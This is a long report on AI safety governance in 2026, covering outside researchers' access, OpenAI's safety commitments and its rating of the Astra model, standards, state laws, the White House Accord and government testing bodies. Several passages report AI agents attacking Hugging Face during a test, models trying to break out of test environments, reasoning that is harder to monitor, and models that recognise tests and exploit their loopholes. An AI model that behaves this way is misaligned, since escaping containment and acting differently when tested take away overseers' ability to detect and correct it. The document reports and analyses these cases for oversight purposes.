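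Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage in research on deployed systems. Developers can see how people use their products and where the products fail, while academics have to rely on press reports and the few conversation logs that have become public. Strauss and colleagues think companies keep their logs private for understandable reasons, since evidence of bias or manipulation could help somebody sue them. Companies don't always study the logs themselves, either. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations while protecting privacy, covered users of its app but not the businesses that build on its models. Those businesses have to add many of their own safeguards, and there is little or no published research on how many of the businesses do so.

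Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access. Verified academics would get limited samples with personal details protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some protection from lawsuits, much as American banks do when they report suspicious payments. This would address the legal reason for secrecy, but few companies are likely to volunteer, because they would still be helping outsiders find faults in their products.

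OpenAI has invited some outside researchers in, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. They will examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems to see whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

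These terms let outsiders investigate questions that only OpenAI's staff could study before. But thezvi points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI also chose the visitors, so a sceptical professor it preferred not to invite would get no access.

### What OpenAI gives its own safety researchers

In 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

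Altman then described the promise differently. In an August 2024 post quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". Those efforts could include filtering and testing for products already on sale, which is useful but was not Superalignment's purpose.

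The 20% figure came up again in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. This is again a different quantity, an increase relative only to the monitored work. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add only 5% to the total, and none of that would be for new research.

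OpenAI also moved people to safety work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that recent events have made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also reports a shift of resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. The increase came partly from new staff and partly from existing researchers who changed subject, and it sped up after the Hugging Face attack.

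That is the best evidence of a real increase, and the increase was the largest of any major research area at OpenAI in absolute terms. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own records and categories, and a growth rate doesn't show what share of the company's effort goes into safety. In its 2023 promise, OpenAI specified a share, so people could later say it had broken the promise.

Hiring more safety staff may not make them more independent. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research. Safety researchers might gain influence by working beside the people who train the models, or they might find it harder to object. Another safety head, David Robinson, left in the autumn and blamed the company's culture and unsafe approach to development. Kommersant's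 *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* adds that OpenAI had earlier dismissed three employees, accusing them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, they show that researchers risk losing their jobs if they take findings outside the company without permission.

### Handing the research to AI

OpenAI also hopes to automate much of the work. Pachocki has made it a priority to build an AI researcher that can keep up with the technology while leaving room for human researchers, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, objected that this did not adequately address the harms people already associate with AI, such as fraud, errors and lost jobs.

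OpenAI's agents can already do part of a researcher's job. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of software. These are mostly engineering tasks. An agent that can monitor a training run can't necessarily judge whether a new alignment method works, and a mistake in that judgement could be much harder to spot than a crashed program.

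Paul Christiano, who led alignment at OpenAI and helped invent RLHF, is not confident in the existing methods. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Patel summarises the plan as a hope that AIs will solve the problem as they rapidly improve. This is a new variant of the charge, in which companies' products are expected to save humanity from the dangers those products create. The plan would also require people to trust research by systems whose own trustworthiness is in question.

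Automation could leave outside researchers further behind those at AI companies. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI's entire gift to the Alignment Project would buy a year of agents for about a dozen researchers at the median rate, or for one at the higher rate. OpenAI presumably pays less than the list price, but a university would usually have to pay it or ask for a discount. Developers can also use their strongest models before anyone else.

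Outsiders may do more good by checking automated research than by trying to match its volume. To check it, they would need the AI agents' full records, including failed experiments, because a company could otherwise publish only the results it liked.

### Separation from academia

Much of the independent research happens outside universities, in nonprofits that train their own recruits and publish on their own forums. Transformer argues that this separation has weakened the field. The same few donors fund many of these nonprofits, and their staff often live, work and socialise together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. A weak idea can spread in such a group because its likely critics share the same assumptions.

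Transformer's best examples concern particular lines of research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore existing work and reinvent its methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted their animals to talk, and they read too much into the animals' behaviour. People who already fear rogue AI could make the same mistake. The group that made the comparison still took the risk seriously and wanted stronger evidence.

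Defenders reply that universities are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. Peer review in computer science is also poor, since overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. On the field's forums, researchers can get detailed criticism within days. The separation wasn't entirely the field's choice. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

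The reply is a good defence of publishing quickly, which most machine-learning researchers now do anyway, but a weaker defence of taking criticism mainly from friends. A nonprofit could post its results immediately and then pay a sceptical statistician to review them. It would lose little time and might persuade people who distrust the movement.

Working with outsiders doesn't seem to make research less successful. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,000 AI papers that came with computer code. Teams that mixed academics and company researchers got more attention from other researchers and programmers, for both their papers and their code, than either group alone. But the mixed teams also tended to adopt the companies' questions and habits, so a university that works with a developer may lose some of the independence that made it a valuable partner. Houssard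 studied AI in general and measured success by attention, so the result is only suggestive for safety research.

Christiano's career shows why independence is hard to find in such a small field. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He then worked on testing models for the American government, and his wife advises Coefficient Giving on AI. OpenAI Foundation has now appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. METR is one of the four groups with new access at OpenAI. Transformer found that people generally handle such ties in good faith, but outsiders can't easily check that, and most of the experts who could check it know the people involved.

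## Setting limits and writing standards

The board committee that Christiano joined can overturn OpenAI managers' decisions about a dangerous model, but it judges those decisions against limits that OpenAI itself wrote. Other limits come from groups of companies, standards bodies and legislatures, and they differ mainly in how easily a company can get out of them.

| Form of limit | Who drafts it | Who can change it | What happens on a breach |
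|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level | The company's staff | The company's leaders | The company investigates itself, unless a law obliges it to follow its own policy |
| An industry code, such as the White House Accord | The companies and the White House | The same parties, and any company can walk away | Bad publicity |
| A technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of experts, many of whom work for companies | The committee, when it reviews the standard | The firm may lose a certificate or a contract |
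| A statute, such as California's SB 53 | Legislators | Legislators | The state can seek a penalty in court |

These forms overlap. A legislature can order a company to follow its own policy, for example, or treat compliance with a technical standard as evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

The threshold that mattered for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy that the company first published in 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. For each, OpenAI set a "High" level, at which a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a "Critical" level, at which it creates a danger of a new kind. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can do either of these things:

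- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

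A group of OpenAI managers called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without consulting them. The board's safety committee can reverse that decision.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

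Four days later, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

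In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In the system card published at launch, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

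It's hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. Between 7 August and 1 September it continued some work on Astra under stricter controls, but it hadn't yet decided that the model was Critical. It announced that decision together with its finding that the safeguards were adequate, so the promise never plainly applied. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

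*Path to Astra* sets requirements for Critical models, but they are very general. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company didn't say what percentage would have been too low. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, had already objected to that phrase in the rules for High models because it could fit any level of danger.

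Some of OpenAI's evidence was reassuring. It built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. However, Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and monitoring is one of the safeguards the company relies on. Someone at OpenAI had to decide whether the better behaviour outweighed the weaker monitoring.

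Inside the company, the chief executive could have rejected the advisory group's recommendation, and the board's committee could have reversed his decision. OpenAI's announcement does not describe what any of them did. There is also some doubt about who carries out the assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

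Outsiders had less say. An executive order that President Trump signed in June asks developers to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials can use this access to find problems, but it doesn't give them the power to block a release. The government can still intervene on national security grounds, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. In the EU, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

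OpenAI's limits have nevertheless delayed a release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders have little way of predicting when a company will make such a decision.

### When a company rewrites its own limit

A company can also change its own safety policy. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it wouldn't release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). That rule measured the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model that would have been riskier without them. The new version allows OpenAI to release a model rated High if safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently, but it no longer specifies what level of remaining risk is too high.

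The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The last condition prevents one kind of race to weaken safeguards. If two companies each promise to stay safer than the other, neither can use the other as an excuse to weaken its own safeguards. But if a less careful third company has made no such promise, both could weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than the third company's.

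Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards weren't adequate for the models it was building. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about Anthropic's models.

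Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but it also means that the pledge was weakest when people would most need it, in a close race between developers of powerful models.

OpenAI kept the word "halt" but interpreted it loosely enough to carry on, while Anthropic removed its promise. Anthropic's change is much easier to detect than a generous reading of a vague rule, because anyone can compare the old and new texts and complain. But once the promise is gone, critics have nothing to hold the company to. Both cases support the 2024 forum essay's warning that a company can drop its safety policy when it becomes inconvenient. They also support Anthropic's point that a limit on one company does little about the others. The obvious remedy for both problems is a limit that someone outside the companies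 sets for all of them.

### What technical standards cover

Standards bodies might seem the natural authors of such a limit, but the best-known AI standards don't contain one.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, monitor the results and correct problems. It can then pay an outside body to certify that it does these things. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers similar activities under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary guidance and offers no certificate.

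ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework are both process standards, which describe how to make decisions about risk without specifying what to decide. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. NIST says its framework doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

Suppose one developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, and another accepts a 1 in 100 chance. If both write down their figures, test their models, keep records and fix the faults they find, both could earn the certificate, even though the second accepts a hundred times as much risk. A drinking water standard, by contrast, sets a maximum amount of lead, and a supplier whose water contains more fails even if its paperwork is excellent.

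It would be difficult to set a maximum level of risk for AI, because nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way a chemist measures lead. Choosing the number would also mean deciding how much danger the public should bear, which standards bodies have no public mandate to do. A process standard is still useful, because a company that has to write down its criteria will find it harder to pretend later that it had none.

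In Europe, standards have more legal force. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

The committee's main task is to write standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The Commission asked for standards on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. These standards wouldn't have settled what to do about Astra, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

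The work is also late. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, the stage when national standards bodies comment and vote, was the one on quality management, and it got there only in October 2025. At that point, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

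Even when the standards are finished, companies will make many of the judgements about which risks are acceptable. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the system's risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. A standard can specify what the provider should consider and how it should document its reasons, and a regulator can challenge those reasons afterwards.

### What the laws leave to developers

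The EU, California and New York have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. All three rely heavily on policies that the developers write.

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate and test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Under the Code of Practice, the levels of risk it will accept and many of its safeguards |
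| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers | Its thresholds, its safeguards and whether to release a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California, under a new state office | Largely the same as California |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Act states developers' duties briefly, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show it in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic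 and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The Code requires signatories to write a safety framework, define in advance what risk they would accept, and proceed with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. OpenAI's own policy has the same structure, but under the Code, the Commission's AI Office can see the framework and dispute it. The Act also allows for fines.

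The Code also requires signatories to consider four dangers, whether or not they think them serious: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying it didn't meet the company's criteria for severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices matched the EU's Code and California's law. That document covers harmful manipulation. The Code thus led OpenAI to restore a subject it had removed from its own list, at least in the document it wrote for regulators.

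California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they will respond if it could. California defines a catastrophe more broadly than OpenAI does. The law covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law doesn't say how likely such an incident has to be before a developer must hold back a model.

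SB 53's most important effect is to turn a company's promises into legal duties. If a developer doesn't follow its published framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can still change the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Under the law, Anthropic could therefore still have removed its pledge from a legally required framework, but would have had to explain why.

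Another gap arises when a company has two documents. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, and that its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to its legal duties. California may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because making fewer commitments reduces their risk of breaking one.

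New York came close to setting a limit itself. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided what was unreasonable, regardless of what the company's own framework allowed. The governor negotiated a version without that ban, much closer to California's law.

Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order meant to limit states' power to regulate AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court.

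### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Critics accuse safety advocates of holding this view, which the president and the company leaders endorsed by signing the accord.

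Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, particularly around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
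4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. But the Accord doesn't set a capability threshold or an acceptable level of risk. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method either, and the companies will meet regularly to write standards and best practices. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

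The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies promised that by 31 December 2026 they would set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor, both to check that their models are safe. By the same day, they would announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They also committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027". Each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

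These dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they will apply, so at first they may have little to check a company against except its own plans. The White House's wording also leaves unclear whether all six companies must meet one minimum or each may choose its own. If each chooses, the Accord will largely repeat the arrangement under which OpenAI assessed Astra, but with an outside auditor.

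### Self-regulation and the companies' interests

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, argues that AI companies need more than their own rules to make decisions in the public interest. Many of the industry's founders and investors disagree. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press report from San Francisco's Tech Week in October, describes them as "ebullient" about the White House's decision not to regulate.

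The case for letting companies regulate themselves is serious and rests mostly on speed. OpenAI changed its security rules within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical. By then, JTC 21 had spent about three years on standards for a different kind of system. A company also knows things about an unreleased model that a legislator can't know, and it can tighten a safeguard during a training run. A detailed statute might have required the wrong tests, and legislators would have needed months to correct it.

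Speed is an argument for letting companies choose the safeguards, but not for letting them decide how much danger other people must accept. A legislature could set that limit, or appoint a regulator to set it, and still let developers decide how to stay within it. Self-regulation also doesn't bind companies that refuse to take part. Moonshot AI, which published the weights of Kimi K3, isn't among the Accord's six signatories.

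One danger of regulation is regulatory capture, in which the companies being regulated shape the rules in their own favour. A large developer might favour expensive tests because it can afford them and a start-up can't, or favour rules against open weights because it sells access to closed models.

Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many AI executives sincerely hold their views on safety, but he warned against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums on their models, while cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are catching up. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the gap had narrowed to just over four months by September. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of American calls to slow development "very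 suspicious", though she also thought the companies were genuinely worried.

Wiblin's account of the federal bill that Anthropic was circulating is more direct evidence of regulatory capture than suspicious timing is. If his account is correct, the bill would ban state disclosure rules and so override the central duty in SB 53.

The companies can answer that their rules have cost them money too. OpenAI wrote in its August post on slowing development that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that had invented the danger to hurt its rivals would have little reason to delay its own best model. The signatories of the Accord also said they would carry out its controls whether or not a law required them, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the audits should give people more confidence in every lab's technology.

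This answer is good evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but capture is still a concern. A company can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer the remedy that hurts its competitors most. The richest developers can also survive a delay that would bankrupt smaller ones.

A rule's content is therefore better evidence of capture than its supporters' motives. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small developers from its heaviest duties, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want. A ban on open weights regardless of a model's capabilities would look much more like protection for companies that sell closed models. Nobody can judge the Accord this way until the six companies write the standards. Smaller developers, hospitals and other customers didn't sign the Accord, so they have no agreed part in the meetings where the companies will write those standards.

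## Testing models and auditing developers

Safety standards achieve little unless somebody checks whether companies and their models meet them. Testers examine the models, for instance by trying to make one plan a cyberattack, while auditors check whether a company follows a stated rule or its own policy.

Suppose a developer promises to monitor every copy of a model that its staff use, but leaves one copy in ten unmonitored. The model could still pass every test, and only somebody who inspected the company's systems would find the gap. Conversely, a company that promised very little may keep all its promises and still release a dangerous model.

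Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning, which can reveal flaws that testing its models would miss. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

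In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, called much of the talk about auditing premature. A financial auditor can check a company's books against accounting rules, but AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection is strong for audits of whether a company is safe, but weaker for audits of whether it monitors every copy of a model, which a competent outsider could check today.

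### The steps of a pre-release test

The table shows who controls each step when four different testers examine a model.

| Step | Developer's own team | METR | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | The developer | METR, within a scope agreed with the developer | UK AISI, for models that developers share | CAISSI, for models that developers share |
| Access | Potentially everything, including versions saved during training | Depends on the agreement, but can include unreleased models | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
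| Time | Until the company's leaders decide to release | Four to 11 weeks in two recent projects | As long as the developer allows | The June executive order asks for a month, for the government as a whole |
| Seeing the result | Managers and perhaps the board | METR and the developer | UK AISI, the developer and other British officials | CAISSI, the developer and other American officials |
| Publishing | The developer | METR, often after the developer's redactions | UK AISI or the developer | The developer, since CAISSI stopped publishing in June |
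| Stopping the release | The company's leaders | No power | No power | No power, though other officials may intervene |

The developer's own testers start out knowing the most about the model and can look for weaknesses they already suspect, but they work for the people who want to release it. Outsiders can be more sceptical, but the developer decides what they see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a four-week assessment. The companies also let METR read raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Without that text, a tester may discover that a model cheated but not learn why.

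Few people see the results at first, even inside METR. Under its security rules, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026). Developers would probably share much less without these rules, but they also leave fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

When outsiders test a model matters as much as how many weeks they get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. If they find a serious problem then, the company must either delay the launch or fix the problem later. The testing may also come too late, because a model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, happened well before the final version existed.

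UK AISI can't stop a release, but developers do publish vulnerabilities it finds. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 listed several, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Trump administration had delayed that model before approving its release. Anthropic's equivalent document for its Mythos and Fable models also listed vulnerabilities found by UK AISI. Neither company's document listed any from CAISI. Publishing a vulnerability warns customers and gives other researchers something to check, but it doesn't prove that the company fixed it.

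CAISSI had a chance to influence a decision in June, when the American government restricted access to Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISSI seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, and that CAISSI's head gave or received a briefing on what it could do. The results appear to have had little effect. Officials and business leaders with access to the president fought over the decision, and no federal agency or company was legally required to listen to CAISSI.

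### CAISSI's decline

That same month, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive order on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Cairncross wanted testing to focus more on security. Other officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

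CAISSI hadn't recovered by 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The investigation found that CAISSI had no permanent head, no current publications and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. In July, Transformer had estimated that the British institute had almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. The estimates differ, but CAISSI is plainly small for an agency meant to examine the world's leading AI companies.

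CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April, the White House forced out its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

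Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, added that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and neglects dangers to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He thought officials should explain their decisions in public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* had reported in September that the government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it.

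Others thought that closeness to Trump might bring CAISSI prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos and Fable supports this view, because CAISSI had expertise but too little influence with the people who made the decision. British experience suggests that a testing institute can be useful while close to political leaders. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute's findings continue to appear in companies' documents. If CAISSI could publish again, its new connection to the White House would be less worrying.

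More money for CAISI would require action from Congress. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a House bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI required. Trump's chief science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more money, since testing experts can easily earn higher salaries at companies.

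OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more support. This is some evidence that companies don't want to do all the checking themselves, although a company may prefer a familiar technical agency to security officials who could delay its products. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it was unclear what government testers were for if companies also hired their own evaluators. A government can answer that it has classified knowledge of weapons and enemy spies that it can't share with every nonprofit.

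### Models that recognise tests

Even well-funded testers have trouble with models that behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release.

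Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar fault. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them than on the road. American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen installed the software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to treat tests differently without anybody intending it, so the test results may mislead its developer as well as the regulator.

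The way testers score a model can also hide problems. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an AI agent had booked the correct flight. A tester would have to look at every step to find a huge mistake the agent might have made along the way. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

A company can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its records of real use, but outsiders usually can't see those records. This is one of the best arguments for letting evaluators work inside the company.

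### Evaluators inside the companies

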